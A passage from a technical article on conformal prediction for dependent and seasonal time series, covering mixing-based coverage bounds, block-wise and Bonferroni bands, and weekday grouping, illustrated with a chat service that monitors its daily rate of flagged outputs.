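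This experiment tests the method less severely than the coefficients suggest, because a good forecast from recent values removes most of the dependence and leaves errors close to the fresh noise, which is independent from step to step. The chat service's forecast is the same constant every day, so its scores keep whatever dependence the rates have. The forecaster probably also contributes to the collapse at 0.999. A series with that coefficient can spend the whole calibration period outside the range on which the model was trained, and the experiment's decision trees extrapolate poorly.

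### Deleting and swapping days

Barber and Pananjady obtain a smaller loss by comparing the series with a rearranged copy of itself. Take ten days, of which day 10 is the newest. Delete days 3 to 7, which leaves

1, 2, 8, 9, 10.

Now start again from the ten days, delete days 4 to 8, and move the later days to the front:

9, 10, 1, 2, 3.

Each arrangement has a run of two days followed by a run of three, but one ends with day 10 and the other with day 3. The switch coefficient Ψ(k, τ) is the total variation distance between the two arrangements, where τ is the number of deleted days and k is the day that moves into last place. In the example, k = 3 and τ = 5.

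If the days are exchangeable, both arrangements have the same distribution and the switch coefficient is zero. If the series is only stationary, each run still has the same distribution in both arrangements, and only the dependence between the runs can differ. Five deleted days separate the runs in both arrangements, so each arrangement is within β(5) of a pair of independent runs, and the two arrangements are within 2β(5) of each other. In general, Ψ(k, τ) is at most 2β(τ) for a stationary series.

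The switch coefficient can be much smaller than this. If a grader's strictness is unknown but constant, β(τ) does not decay as τ grows, but every switch coefficient is zero because the days are exchangeable.

### Why a few deleted scores hardly matter

The proof relies on the stability of quantiles, meaning that deleting a few scores from a long list barely changes them. For the chat service, day 200 falls inside the band exactly when its score is among the 180 smallest of all 200. If we delete any ten scores, the 170th smallest of the remaining 190 lies between the 170th and 180th smallest of the full 200.

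Choose a day k and form the two arrangements with τ = 10. If day 200 scores no more than the 170th smallest value in the first arrangement, it is among the 180 smallest of the full list and falls inside the band. Changing to the second arrangement puts day k in the last place and alters the probability of this event by at most Ψ(k, 10). There the event certainly happens if day k is among the 170 smallest of the full list. Hence

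P(day 200 is inside the band) ≥ P(day k is among the 170 smallest) − Ψ(k, 10).

This holds for every k from 1 to 200. If no scores are tied, exactly 170 of the 200 days have scores among the 170 smallest, so the probabilities on the right average 85% under any form of dependence. Coverage is therefore at least 85% minus the average switch coefficient. This argument avoids the square root because it doesn't require the limit to be close to its ideal value.

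Barber and Pananjady also allow the forecast to use the previous L days, which they call its memory. A forecast with memory leaves only n−L scores, because the first L days lack enough history. Two scores also have to lie further apart before the data behind them are separated by τ days. For a stationary series and a score fixed from separate data, coverage is at least

1 − α − min over τ of [ (τ + L)/(n − L + 1) + 2β(τ) ].

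The guarantee is valid for any τ, and taking the minimum over τ gives the smallest coverage loss. A longer gap reduces β(τ) but requires more deletions. With n = 199, τ = 10 and β(10) = 0.005, a forecast without memory loses 10/200 + 0.01, or six percentage points, which lowers guaranteed coverage from 90% to 84%. If the forecast uses the last seven days, the loss is 17/193 + 0.01, and guaranteed coverage falls to about 80%.

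The lower figure is no reason to avoid such a forecast. Memory increases the bound on coverage loss because overlapping histories could make the scores dependent, and the term L/(n−L+1) remains even if the days are independent. In practice, a good forecast usually makes the scores less dependent than the rates. Barber and Pananjady's theorem also has a version that uses the switch coefficients of the scores directly. An operator who knew that the errors were nearly independent could use this version to avoid most of the penalty.

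### Scores fitted on the same series

The chat service takes its centre from the 60 days just before calibration, so the centre may suit the first calibration days too well and make the limit too low. Barber and Pananjady deal with this by ignoring the first τ* calibration scores in the proof, though the operator still uses them to set the limit. If there are n calibration days, the loss becomes at most

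(τ + ατ* + L)/(n − τ* − L + 1) + 2β(τ) + 2β(τ*),

again minimised over both gaps. The ignored scores cost little in the numerator because they are multiplied by α. With both gaps equal to ten days, the chat service's guarantee falls from 84% to 82%.

The operator can instead leave a gap by discarding the first ten days after the fitting period. The term ατ* then disappears, but 2β(τ*) remains because ten days may not remove all of the dependence. The table below compares the choices, assuming that the gap is taken from the 199 days.

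| How the operator fits the score | Constant centre | Forecast from the last 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| On separate, independent data | 84.0% | 80.2% |
| On the days just before calibration | 82.2% | 78.2% |
| On earlier days, followed by a ten-day gap | 82.7% | 78.7% |

The gap improves the guarantee by only half a percentage point. The true gain is likely to be even smaller for a constant averaged over 60 days, since a single number can't fit the recent past very closely. The case for leaving a gap is stronger when the model is flexible and partly memorises its training data.

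### How close the bound is to the truth

A guarantee of 84% is a lower bound, so actual coverage may be higher. Barber and Pananjady test their bound by constructing, for any b between 0 and 1, a stationary series for which the minimised loss in the bound is at most b, yet coverage is at most (1−α)(1−b/4). With probability b/4, the whole series climbs steadily through a very long list of values, so the newest score is almost always the largest and the band misses it. Otherwise, all days are independent. With b = 0.06 and α = 10%, coverage is at most 88.65%. Among series for which the bound gives a loss of six points, the lowest coverage is therefore between 84% and 88.65%.

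This proves that the bound is tight up to a constant factor, here about 4.4. However, the example is unusual because its dependence does not fade with time. It shows that the term in β(τ) is necessary, but it provides little evidence about whether the term τ/n is realistic for dependence that does fade.

In their simulation, each forecast error is the sum of the latest t+1 independent normal shocks, so errors more than t days apart are independent. The simulated forecaster knows the true regression function, and the score is the absolute error. Over a million trials for each setting, coverage was 90% at t = 0 and below 90% for every other t, with a loss that appeared to grow in proportion to t/n. The theorem gives a loss of at most t/(n+1) for this process, which is also nearly proportional to t/n, unlike a bound of order √(t/n). At t = 10 and n = 199, t/(n+1) is 5 percentage points and √(t/n)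 is about 22, before any constants.

Dependence can also make the band too wide. If no scores are tied, Barber and Pananjady prove an upper limit on coverage that adds the same loss term instead of subtracting it. For the chat service with a centre from separate data, the two limits put coverage between 84% and 96%. An operator who sees fewer alarms than expected therefore can't conclude that the days are independent.

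Setting α to 4% would restore a 90% guarantee, since the six-point loss does not depend on α. The limit would then be the 192nd smallest score instead of the 180th. For normally distributed counts on a day of ordinary volume, this widens the band from 41 to 51 flags on either side of the centre. If the true level rose by 15%, the daily chance of an alarm would fall from 43% to about 28%. That is a large drop in detection to guard against a coverage loss that, judging by the simulations, is usually much smaller than six points. For a monitor, it seems better to keep the limit at the 180th score and accept a false-alarm rate that may be somewhat above 10%.

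### Where a value for β could come from

The value β(10) = 0.005 is an assumption. The operator cannot observe the mixing coefficient directly, because it depends on the joint distribution of the whole past and the whole future, and the operator has only one record of 199 days. In their work on financial data, Oliveira and colleagues call mixing delicate to assess and treat quickly vanishing autocorrelation as a reasonable indication of it. But correlation measures only linear association. The values in a series with calm and turbulent spells can be uncorrelated but strongly dependent, because a large deviation in either direction makes another large one more likely.

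Modelling the series gives a rough estimate of the lost coverage. In a Gaussian autoregression, with the centre taken from separate data and the best choice of τ, the guarantee for 199 days is about 86% if neighbouring days have correlation 0.5, 84% at 0.7 and 73% at 0.9. If the correlation estimated from 199 days is 0.7, the true value could easily be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8, for which the guarantees are 85% and 81%. The calculation also assumes that the autoregression is the right model, and conformal prediction was supposed to make such assumptions unnecessary. A yearly cycle would hardly show in a record of this length.

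It is more sensible to use the bound to compare designs, since it does not certify a particular coverage. It implies that doubling the length of the record roughly halves the loss from short-range dependence, and that dependence lasting two months is dangerous with 199 days of data. The bound also assumes a stationary series, so it does not apply if usage shifts gradually.

### A bound without mixing

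Some series never become β-mixing even though they forget their past in every practical sense. Zhai and colleagues give an example in which each value is the average of the previous value and a fair coin toss:

Yₜ = (Yₜ₋₁ + εₜ)/2, with εₜ equal to 0 or 1.

In binary notation, each new toss becomes the first digit after the point and pushes all earlier tosses one place to the right. An old toss therefore has almost no effect on today's value, and the correlation between two values halves with each additional day between them. Yet today's value contains all past tosses in its digits, so someone who knew it exactly could work out every earlier value. The same holds for the scores |Yₜ − 1/2|. *Valid and Efficient Split Conformal Regression for Time Series* (2026) shows that the mixing and switch coefficients of this series all equal one, so the bounds based on them guarantee nothing.

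Zhai and colleagues therefore measure dependence by changing one shock. They treat each score as a function of independent random shocks up to that day, replace a single shock with a fresh copy, and ask how likely the score k days later is to cross a given threshold as a result. Let θₖ be the square root of that probability, for the threshold at which it is largest, and let Θ be the sum of θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on. If the scores have a continuous distribution and

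2/n + (2Θ²/n)^(1/3) < min(α, 1 − α),

then coverage differs from 1−α by at most

2/n + 3(Θ²/(4n))^(1/3).

The theorem needs no mixing condition, but its guarantee is weak unless the calibration set is very large. Even for independent scores, Θ is about 0.71, because replacing a day's shock replaces that day's score. With Θ = 1 and α = 10%, the theorem requires 2,060 calibration points, or more than five years of daily data, and at that size it guarantees only 75% coverage. The chat service would need about 54,000 days of data to reduce the possible loss to five percentage points.

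A second form of the bound shrinks faster, like 1/√n. It requires the distribution of each score, given all earlier shocks, to have a bounded density near the limit. The coin-toss series does not meet this requirement, because its next value can take only two values once the past is known.

In simulations, coverage is much higher than these guarantees. Zhai and colleagues tested a variant of the coin-toss series that squares each value and is also not mixing. A 90% band covered 88.8% of the time with 32 calibration points and 90.19% with 4,096. They say their theoretical result extends guarantees to more kinds of series but does not improve on the coverage loss of order (log n)/n that Barber and Pananjady's bound gives when β(τ) falls exponentially.

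The failure of mixing in this example is less worrying for a metric based on counts, because the dependence that ruined the bound is in digits that no operator records. Suppose a dashboard stored only the first ten binary digits of each coin-toss value. Each stored value would then depend only on the latest ten tosses, so values ten or more days apart would be independent. Barber and Pananjady's bound would then guarantee 85.5% coverage with 199 days.

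### What marginal coverage hides

A band can have exactly the right marginal coverage and still miss in clusters. Suppose the chat service misses on 70% of days that follow a miss and on 3.3% of days that follow a hit. The overall rate of misses is then 10%, because

0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.033 = 0.10.

This is a two-state Markov chain, in which the chance of a miss depends only on whether the band missed the day before. Runs of misses last 3.3 days on average, compared with 1.1 days if misses were independent. Both cases produce about 36 misses a year, but the chain groups them into about 11 episodes instead of 33. On the day after a miss, the band's coverage is 30%.

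Weak long-range dependence does not prevent this. Oliveira and colleagues give an explicit formula for the mixing coefficient of a two-state chain, which here is 0.18 × (2/3)^(τ+1), where τ is the number of days in between. At τ = 10 this is 0.002, less than half the value assumed for the chat service. If nothing else links one day's score to the next, the chain comfortably satisfies the assumption behind the 84% guarantee, which applies to the average day and not to the day after a miss.

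Oliveira and colleagues found a mild form of the same problem in minute-by-minute financial returns from 2021. With 500 calibration points, a 90% band for the euro's exchange rate against the dollar covered 87.6% of returns in volatile periods and 90.1% in calm ones. With 5,000 points, coverage was 89.9% and 90.1%. They forecast each return from recent ones and recalibrated the band every minute, so it could adapt to volatility, unlike a fixed band around a constant.

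Clustering matters most to an operator who treats several alarms in a row as strong evidence of a fault. If misses were independent, a third or later consecutive miss would occur about once every three years. In the two-state chain, one occurs on about 18 days a year, even though the service has not changed. A rule based on repeated alarms therefore has to allow for the clustering of ordinary misses. So does any test of realised coverage, for which Zhai and colleagues prove a central limit theorem.

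## Block-wise bands for a week or longer

A band that covers each day with probability 90% often fails to cover a whole week. If the days were independent, all seven would fall inside the band with probability 0.9⁷, or 48%, so more than half of all ordinary weeks would contain a false alarm. When misses cluster, more weeks have no false alarm. In the two-state chain above, where a miss follows a hit only 3.3% of the time, all seven days fall inside with probability 0.9 × 0.9667⁶, or 73%. An operator who reviews the service once a week needs a simultaneous band, which is meant to contain every value in a stretch of days.

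The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted chance of a miss among the days. If each daily band misses with probability at most 10%/7, or 1.43%, the chance of any miss during the week is at most 10%, regardless of how the days depend on one another. *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) applies the correction to forecasts several steps ahead, using a collection of separate series and treating each whole series as one exchangeable unit. For a week, the minimum calibration size rises from 9 days to 7/0.1 − 1 = 69 days. With 199 days, the limit becomes the 198th smallest score, which is about 64 flags from the centre instead of 41 if the counts are normally distributed.

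If the days are exchangeable, the correction wastes little. All seven new days stay below the third-largest calibration score exactly when the three largest of all 206 scores belong to calibration days. The probability of this is

(199/206) × (198/205) × (197/204) = 90.1%,

so the third-largest score would do, and the correction picks the second-largest. Dependence within the week increases the waste. If the seven days always missed together, the ordinary 90% limit would be enough for the week, and the corrected band would cover 99% of weeks.

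Dependence on the calibration days has the opposite effect, because each daily band may cover less than it should. The bound worked out above for the chat service allows each day's coverage to drop by up to six percentage points, which lowers the daily guarantee from 99% to 93%. The chance of a miss is then at most 7% a day and at most 49% over seven days, so the guarantee for the week is only 51%.

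### Shifting the series by whole weeks

*Exact and Robust Conformal Inference Methods for Predictive Machine Learning* (Chernozhukov, Wüthrich and Zhu, 2018) ranks whole blocks of days instead of adding up daily errors. For a one-week block, the method works as follows.

1. Propose a value for each of the coming seven days and append these values to the record.
2. Compute the forecast errors and combine those of the last seven days into one number, the block score.
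3. Move the first week of the series to the end and compute the score of the new last seven days. Repeat until every week has stood in last place once.
4. Count the arrangements, including the original one, that score at least as high as the original, and divide by the number of arrangements. This fraction is the p-value of the proposal.
5. Keep the proposal if its p-value exceeds α. The proposals kept in this way form the prediction set.

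In the general version, the operator refits the forecasting model for each proposal with the proposed values included, as in full conformal prediction. *An Exact and Robust Conformal Inference Method for Counterfactual and Synthetic Controls* (Chernozhukov, Wüthrich and Zhu, 2019) uses the same idea to estimate the effects of policies. In a simulation with 19 earlier periods and a forecast built from 50 comparison series, the false-alarm rate was close to its target when the fit included the proposed values and far from it when the fit left them out.

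The refitting can take a lot of computation. With 100 candidate values for each day, a week has 10¹⁴ possible proposals. Chernozhukov and colleagues point out that an operator can instead fit the model once on earlier data and shift only the calibration days. The chat service can do this because its centre and its formula for sd(N) come from the 60 earlier days.

### A limit for every day at once

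Let the score of a week be the largest of its seven daily scores |rate − c|/sd(N). The largest score is at most q exactly when all seven are, so the prediction set consists of a lower and an upper limit for each day,

c − q·sd(N) and c + q·sd(N),

and the operator needs no grid of proposals. Dividing by sd(N) matters here. *Scaling-Score Conformal Prediction for Multi-Target Regression* (2026) points out that the maximum of unscaled errors also gives valid joint coverage, but its regions are too wide if the components vary on different scales. For the chat service, a noisy Sunday with 50,000 conversations would widen the limits for all the busy days.

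The latest 182 of the 199 calibration days form 26 whole weeks. The coming week makes 27 blocks, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/27, or 3.7%. At α = 10%, the operator keeps a proposed week if at least two past weeks score at least as high, because 3/27 is above 10% and 2/27 is below. The limit q is therefore the second-highest of the 26 weekly scores. If the weeks are exchangeable and no scores are tied, the band contains the whole coming week with probability 25/27, or 92.6%.

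Suppose the two highest weekly scores are 2.81 and 2.50. With q = 2.50, the limits are 179 and 301 flags on a day with 200,000 conversations, and 38 and 82 on a day with 50,000. The day with 290 flags that set off an alarm under the daily band is now within the limits. A day with 310 flags would score 2.83, higher than every past week, and give the week a p-value of 1/27. The operator can notice this the same day, since the daily limits depend only on past weeks and each day's volume.

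The method needs at least 1/α blocks for a finite band. The table compares this requirement with that of the Bonferroni correction.

| Coverage of the whole week | Past weeks for the block method | Past days for Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 (63 days) | 69 |
| 95% | 19 (133 days) | 139 |
| 99% | 99 (693 days) | 699 |

Using blocks therefore does not reduce the amount of data needed. A 99% band for a week requires nearly two years of data with either method. The coverage of a band built from 26 weeks is also imprecise. If the weeks are independent, its long-run coverage follows a Beta(25, 2) distribution, with a standard deviation of about five percentage points, compared with two for the daily band.

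The largest daily score is poor at detecting a small rise that lasts all week. Suppose the level rises by 15%, to 276 flags, and the days are independent and normally distributed. The weekly band then raises at least one alarm in about 68% of weeks. A block score based on the absolute difference between the week's total and its expected value would raise one in about 98%, at a similar false-alarm rate. Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019) suggest a score of this kind for changes in the average. This score limits only the weekly total, not single days, and the operator has to wait until the week ends to use it.

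Ranking weekly totals also accounts for dependence between days. If neighbouring days had a correlation of 0.69, the standard deviation of the weekly total would nearly double, from 65 to 123 flags. The operator would not need to estimate the correlation, because the past weekly totals would already vary that much.

### Exact coverage and the join between end and start

Chernozhukov and colleagues prove that coverage is at least 1−α if shifting the series by whole blocks leaves its joint distribution unchanged. The proof resembles the rank argument for single days. Let K be the number of arrangements, and call an arrangement extreme if its score exceeds the ⌈K(1−α)⌉-th smallest of the K scores. At most αK arrangements can be extreme. The shifts form a group, meaning that one shift followed by another is again one of the K shifts, so starting from any arrangement produces the same list of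 scores and the same cut-off. If all arrangements have the same distribution, each is therefore extreme with the same probability, at most α. The original series is one of the arrangements, so the band misses with probability at most α.

The theorem concerns only 27 of the 189! possible orderings of the example's 189 days. It allows any dependence within a week, as long as the weeks are exchangeable.

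Stationarity does not guarantee that these shifts preserve the joint distribution. It means that a stretch of the series has the same distribution wherever it starts, but the shifts move the days around a ring and join the two ends of the series. For example, suppose neighbouring days in a stationary series have a correlation of 0.69, and the first week is moved to the end. Day 189 is now next to day 1, and their correlation is practically zero, while all other neighbours still have a correlation of 0.69.

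One false join among 189 usually does little harm. An exception is the steadily climbing series in Barber and Pananjady's example, which is stationary but nearly always has its highest values in the last week. If the score grows with the values, a band built from past weeks would nearly always fail to cover that week.

### Approximate coverage for dependent weeks

For series that do not satisfy the exact theorem, Chernozhukov and colleagues compare the score with an oracle score, the score one would compute if one knew the true forecasting rule. They make two main assumptions. The first is approximate ergodicity. The share of arrangements whose oracle score lies below any given level must be within δ₁ of the true probability, except with probability γ₁. The second is consistency. The computed scores must have a root-mean-square error of at most δ₂ across the arrangements, and the score of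 the coming block must also be within δ₂ of its oracle value, except with probability γ₂. If the density of the oracle score never exceeds D, coverage differs from 1−α by at most

6δ₁ + 4δ₂ + 2D(δ₂ + 2√δ₂) + γ₁ + γ₂.

The square root arises because an average error only loosely limits the error in any one score. If the root-mean-square error is δ₂, at most a share δ₂ of the scores can be wrong by √δ₂ or more. The remaining scores can fall on the wrong side of a threshold only if their oracle values lie within √δ₂ of it, which is true for a share of about 2D√δ₂.

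Diquigiovanni, Fontana and Vantini (2021), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Bands for Multivariate Functional Time Series*, prove a sharper version for scores fitted once on separate training data. Their bound is

3δ₁ + δ₂ + D(δ₂ + 2√δ₂) + γ₁ + γ₂.

Most of the improvement comes from treating errors in the two directions separately. The earlier proof counts both at once, which doubles the first terms.

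Even the sharper bound is weak for half a year of data. Suppose the computed score equals the oracle score, so that δ₂ and γ₂ are zero. The proof then gives a coverage loss of δ₁ + γ₁, and for 27 independent weeks the smallest value of this sum that a standard inequality allows is about 31 percentage points. The theorem would therefore guarantee coverage of about 60%, while the rank argument gives 92.6% for the same weeks.

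Lemma 1 in the 2018 paper by Chernozhukov and colleagues derives ergodicity from strong mixing, a weaker condition than the β-mixing used above. If the strong mixing coefficients of the block scores add up to at most M, the mean squared value of the largest deviation is at most

((1 + 4M)/K) × (3 + log K/(2 log 2))².

Dividing this by δ₁² bounds the probability γ₁ of a deviation larger than δ₁. The published statement of the lemma has δ₁ in the denominator, but the proof correctly has δ₁². The loss of coverage therefore shrinks like K^(−1/3), apart from logarithms, so halving it takes eight times as many weeks, rather than the four times that δ₁ would imply. For 27 independent weeks, the bound on the mean squared deviation is 1.07. Two probabilities can't differ by more than one, so the lemma is informative only for much longer records.

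### Overlapping blocks

The operator can also shift the series by one day at a time. This gives 189 arrangements instead of 27, and p-values in steps of 0.5% instead of 3.7%. The finer steps add little information, because neighbouring windows share six of their seven days.

If a window's score is its largest daily score, the smallest possible p-value doesn't fall. When the coming week contains the most extreme day in the whole series, seven of the 189 windows contain that day, so all seven have the same score as the coming week. The p-value is then 7/189, or 1/27 again. A score based on the weekly total can produce smaller p-values, but they still come from only 27 weeks of data.

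Overlapping windows also cross the join. Six of them combine the last days of the coming week with days from half a year earlier, and another six combine days from the coming week with days from the week before it. Because all twelve contain proposed values, the operator can no longer read the limits off a list of past scores.

The theoretical bounds here also depend on the record's length in weeks. For overlapping blocks, Lemma 1 bounds γ₁ by a multiple of log K/(δ₁√K), where K is still 27 and not 189. Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019) similarly obtain an error term of order (T*/T₀)^(1/4) log T, where T* is the length of the coming block, T₀ is the length of the past record, and T is their sum. They note that using all orderings of single days would give even finer p-values, but they can justify this only if the errors are independent.

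### What simulations say about longer blocks

Chernozhukov and colleagues (2018) tested their method on a regression with 100 explanatory variables, only five of which affected the outcome. The errors followed an autoregression with a coefficient between 0 and 0.95. They simulated series of 100 and 200 observations 2,000 times and fitted the model with the lasso, which sets many regression coefficients to zero. Coverage was very close to the 90% target over a wide range of autoregressive coefficients and fell below it only at very high ones. The intervals also became narrower once the autoregressive coefficient passed about 0.6, probably because strongly dependent errors vary less within a short record than over the long run.

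However, every block in this experiment was a single observation. The lasso gives the same fit whatever the order of the observations, so shifting by single observations ranks the last error among all the errors, as ordinary full conformal prediction does. The results are good evidence that this ranking tolerates serial dependence, but they provide no evidence about week-long blocks.

Diquigiovanni and colleagues tested longer blocks, of three and six observations, in simulations of up to 1,000 time points. Across 139 combinations of settings, the coverage of a 75% band ranged from 72.9% to 76.5%. Longer blocks made the band's width more variable without a clear gain in coverage, and they recommend blocks of length one. Their score uses only the last observation of each block, so a block length of three discards two of every three calibration scores. The finding is therefore evidence against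 spacing scores out to reduce their dependence, but not against a weekly score that uses all seven days.

Better evidence for long blocks comes from a different task. In *DOMIC*, Kang and Seo (2026) test whether the relation between two variables changed at some point in a series. When each variable followed an autoregression and nothing changed, permuting single time points gave false alarms in 24.5% of simulations, against a target of 5%. Permuting blocks of 20 or 50 points brought the rate close to 5% but left the test with little power. In one setting with a moderate change, it raised an alarm in 7.0% of simulations, about as often as with no change. Kang and Seo explain that longer blocks carry less dependence across their boundaries but leave fewer blocks to rearrange, a trade-off that also applies to the chat service.

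### The objection about consistency

Oliveira and colleagues object that, for dependent data, the block method requires a model that learns the oracle score consistently. Ordinary split conformal prediction has a guarantee for such data however bad the model is. They also call the block construction slightly convoluted but concede that strong mixing is a weaker assumption than their own.

The objection is serious for a neural network trained on a few months of data, because the network's errors may never approach those of the true forecasting rule. It matters much less if the score is a fixed formula. A score fixed using separate data can serve as its own oracle, even if its centre is badly chosen, so the consistency condition holds automatically. Diquigiovanni and colleagues make the related point that the condition may hold for a wrong model if its forecasts converge to a limit.

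The operator can also use the weekly score without the block theory. Weekly scores from a stationary daily series are also stationary, so Barber and Pananjady's bound applies to them, with weeks in place of days. For the autoregression used above, β is about 0.016 at a gap of seven days. Deleting one week therefore lowers guaranteed coverage by 1/27 + 2 × 0.016, or about seven percentage points, from 92.6% to about 86%. Under the same assumptions, the Bonferroni band guarantees only 51%, though its actual coverage is probably far higher. The main advantage of a block score is that the week incurs the loss from serial dependence once instead of seven times.

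### Curves and forecasts several days ahead

A week of daily rates is a short curve, and statisticians have built similar bands for longer ones. *Conformal Prediction Bands for Multivariate Functional Data* (2021) covers independent curves, and Diquigiovanni and colleagues apply its score to time series. They divide the error at each point by the standard deviation of the training errors at that point, and use the largest ratio as the score. The band is therefore wider where the curve is harder to predict. An operator could use the same score for the 24 hourly rates of a day, with wider limits at night, when few people use the service. *Conformal Prediction Bands for Two-Dimensional Functional Time Series* (2022) extends the method to surfaces and uses it to predict the level of the Black Sea from day to day.

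Diquigiovanni and colleagues tested their bands on the Italian market for stored gas, where each day has one curve of offers and one of bids. With a moving window of 43 training days and 39 calibration days, a 75% band contained both whole curves on 75.5% of 184 days. The misses were concentrated in September and October 2019, so coverage in those months was lower than the average. They also chose the window length after comparing results on the same 184 days, which an operator could not do in real time.

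A simultaneous band also gives limits on anything calculated from the whole curve. The market price lies where the two gas curves cross, so whenever both curves stay in their bands, the price and quantity must lie where the bands overlap. That region contained the actual price and quantity on 97.8% of days. These limits can be very loose. For the chat service, a band of 179 to 301 flags on each of seven days allows a weekly total anywhere from 1,253 to 2,107.

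The constant centre used for the chat service is equally good for every day of the coming week. A forecast based on recent rates is less accurate for later days, because one made on Sunday for the following Saturday cannot use the days in between. *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (He and Yang, 2026) allows for this by scaling the errors separately for each horizon, the number of days ahead. For every past day, the method takes the forecasts for the next H days and divides each squared error by a rolling average of earlier squared errors at the same horizon. The day's score is the average of these ratios. Past days whose conditions resembled today's get more weight, so that the region can widen when conditions are hard to forecast.

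Their region limits the sum of the scaled squared errors, so it is not a band. One day may deviate further if the others are close to their forecasts. For seven independent normal errors with known scales, a 90% region of this shape allows one day to deviate by up to 3.5 standard deviations, while a 90% simultaneous band allows up to 2.4. A sum of squares is more sensitive to moderate errors on many days, but the operator can't draw the region as a pair of limits on a dashboard.

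He and Yang calculate a new score every day, so successive scores share much of their data. For stationary series whose β-mixing coefficients fall fast enough, their bound on the coverage error includes a term of order √(D/n), where each score uses D + 1 days of data and n is the number of scores. With a seven-day horizon, a 28-day rolling average and forecasts that need no recent data, D is 40 and the chat service's 199 days provide 159 scores. The term is then about 0.5 before any constants. They also prove that no method can achieve a better rate for all scores that use the same number of days, although some scores are easier to calibrate than others.

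## Seasonal patterns and forecast errors

The chat service example has so far treated all days of the week alike. Suppose instead that its average of 240 flags a day hides a weekly cycle, with a mean of 234 on weekdays and 255 on weekend days, and standard deviations of 16 and 35. The service still grades 200,000 conversations every day, and the standard deviation over all days is still about 25. If counts are normally distributed within each group, a band from 200 to 280 flags covers 98% of weekdays but only 70% of weekend days. Its average coverage over a week is

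(5 × 98% + 2 × 70%) / 7 = 90%,

so the marginal figure gives no hint of a problem. In a year without any real change, the operator would get about 36 false alarms, 31 of them on Saturdays and Sundays.

On weekdays the band is too wide. If the weekday level rose by 15%, from 234 flags to 269, this band would trigger an alarm on 25% of weekdays. A band calibrated for weekdays alone would extend only 26 flags either side of 234 and would trigger an alarm on 71% of them.

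A weekly cycle breaks exchangeability even if the days are independent, so the rank argument does not apply to the whole record. *conformalForecast*, a 2026 paper on a software package for time series, warns that neither marginal nor long-run coverage implies coverage in every local window, and a weekend is such a window.

### Why the cycle never mixes away

The mixing bounds for dependent series require a stationary series whose mixing coefficients β(τ) shrink as the time gap τ grows. A weekly cycle violates one of these conditions. If day 1 is always a Monday, the distribution of each day depends on its date, so the series is not stationary. If day 1 falls on a random weekday, the series is stationary, but a long enough past reveals the weekday of every future date. An independent run of the same process would match those weekdays only one time in seven. β(τ) therefore stays close to 6/7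 at every gap, and a coverage bound that subtracts 2β(τ) is negative, so it gives no guarantee.

Average coverage over the week still has a lower bound. Suppose day 1 falls on a random weekday and the days are otherwise independent. In Barber and Pananjady's deletion argument, deleting three of the 200 days makes every switch coefficient zero, because 203 is a multiple of seven and both arrangements then have the same weekday pattern. Coverage for a day whose weekday is random is therefore at least 90% − 3/200, or 88.5%, although coverage for a Saturday can still be 70%.

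### Evidence of cycles in chatbot use

Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *It's About Time*, sorted 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot by topic, sampling about 144,000 a day from January to September 2025. Programming was more common than games on weekdays and less common at weekends, consistently enough for the researchers to identify weekdays from the two curves. Work and career was the leading topic on desktop computers from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. Religion and philosophy rose in the rankings at night, and some school-related subjects fell in summer.

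They report each topic's rank but not its share, so their results don't show how much traffic moved. A small shift can matter. In the earlier example, with flag rates of 1% for coding and 6% for health, raising the share of health questions from 20% to 24% raises the overall flag rate from 2% to 2.2%, a relative increase of 10%.

Weekly usage patterns also differ between services. *Using AI-based Learning Assistants in Higher Education* (2026) reports that students used the learning assistant Syntea most on Tuesdays and least on Sundays. OpenAI's *Learning never stops* (2026) reports that US prompts about classwork and homework climb on Sunday evenings. They peak at more than 460 million messages a week during the school year and stay above 180 million in summer.

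The idea that chatbot use follows the school year dates from ChatGPT's first summer, when the AI researcher François Chollet told Fortune (2023) that its use was starting to look seasonal. Later evidence comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many companies. Futurism reports that OpenAI's models generated 79.6 billion tokens a day there in May 2025 and 36.7 billion in June, with dips at weekends. TechRadar reports that the figure was back to about 78 billion by September 18. One summer is weak evidence of a yearly cycle, and OpenRouter's customers may also have switched to other companies' models.

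These sources show that traffic follows the calendar, but none gives a flagged-output rate by weekday or term. Each operator has to measure how the calendar affects that rate.

### Separate limits for weekdays and weekends

Mondrian conformal prediction divides the calibration days into groups, such as weekdays and weekends, and ranks each new day only against its own group. The rank argument then applies within each group, so the method guarantees 90% coverage for both weekdays and weekends as long as the days within each group are exchangeable, even if weekend days aren't exchangeable with weekdays.

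Calibrating weekdays and weekends separately leaves fewer scores in each group. If the chat service's 199 days consist of 143 weekdays and 56 weekend days, the limits are the 130th smallest weekday score and the 52nd smallest weekend score. If days are independent, the long-run coverage of a band varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points for weekdays and 3.7 for weekends, compared with 2.1 for a single group of 199.

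Seven groups, one for each day of the week, would have only 28 or 29 days each. In a group of 28, the limit is the second-largest score and the standard deviation of coverage is 4.6 points. Each group gains one day per week, so it needs at least 9 weeks of data at α = 10% and 99 weeks at α = 1%. With 28 weeks of data, the lowest usable α is 1/29, or 3.4%.

A group with few scores can use a limit computed from the whole record. *Climate-Invariant Conformal Prediction Intervals for Multi-Horizon Solar and Wind Forecasting* (2026) groups solar forecasts by clock hour and uses this pooled limit for any group with fewer than 30 scores. Under that rule, all seven weekday groups of the chat service would use the pooled limit, which would undo the grouping. Two groups would work better here unless a particular day, such as Monday, clearly differs from other weekdays.

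In *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Weather Forecasting* (2026), setting separate limits for each season modestly improved coverage. For forecasts 120 hours ahead with a 90% target, the largest seasonal deviation from the target fell from 2.1 percentage points to 1.0. Calibrating on the latest 90 days instead raised the deviation to 3.5 points, probably because that window still contains many errors from the previous season.

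Grouping days by both weekday and month would need 84 groups. *Parameter-Free and Group Conditional Online Conformal Prediction* (2026) avoids this for stock prices by letting groups overlap, so one day can count as a Monday, a January day and a first-quarter day. Its bands adjust as results arrive.

### Forecasting the cycle and its spread

The operator can instead put the cycle into the score and keep all 199 days in one ranking. Let g stand for the type of day, weekday or weekend. With a separate centre and between-day standard deviation for each type, the score is

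S = |rate − c_g| / √( c_g(1 − c_g)/N + b_g² ).

At 200,000 conversations, b_g is about 5 flags on weekdays and 31 on weekends. The table shows what each remedy achieves in the example, assuming the operator knows the means and spreads exactly and has a long calibration record.

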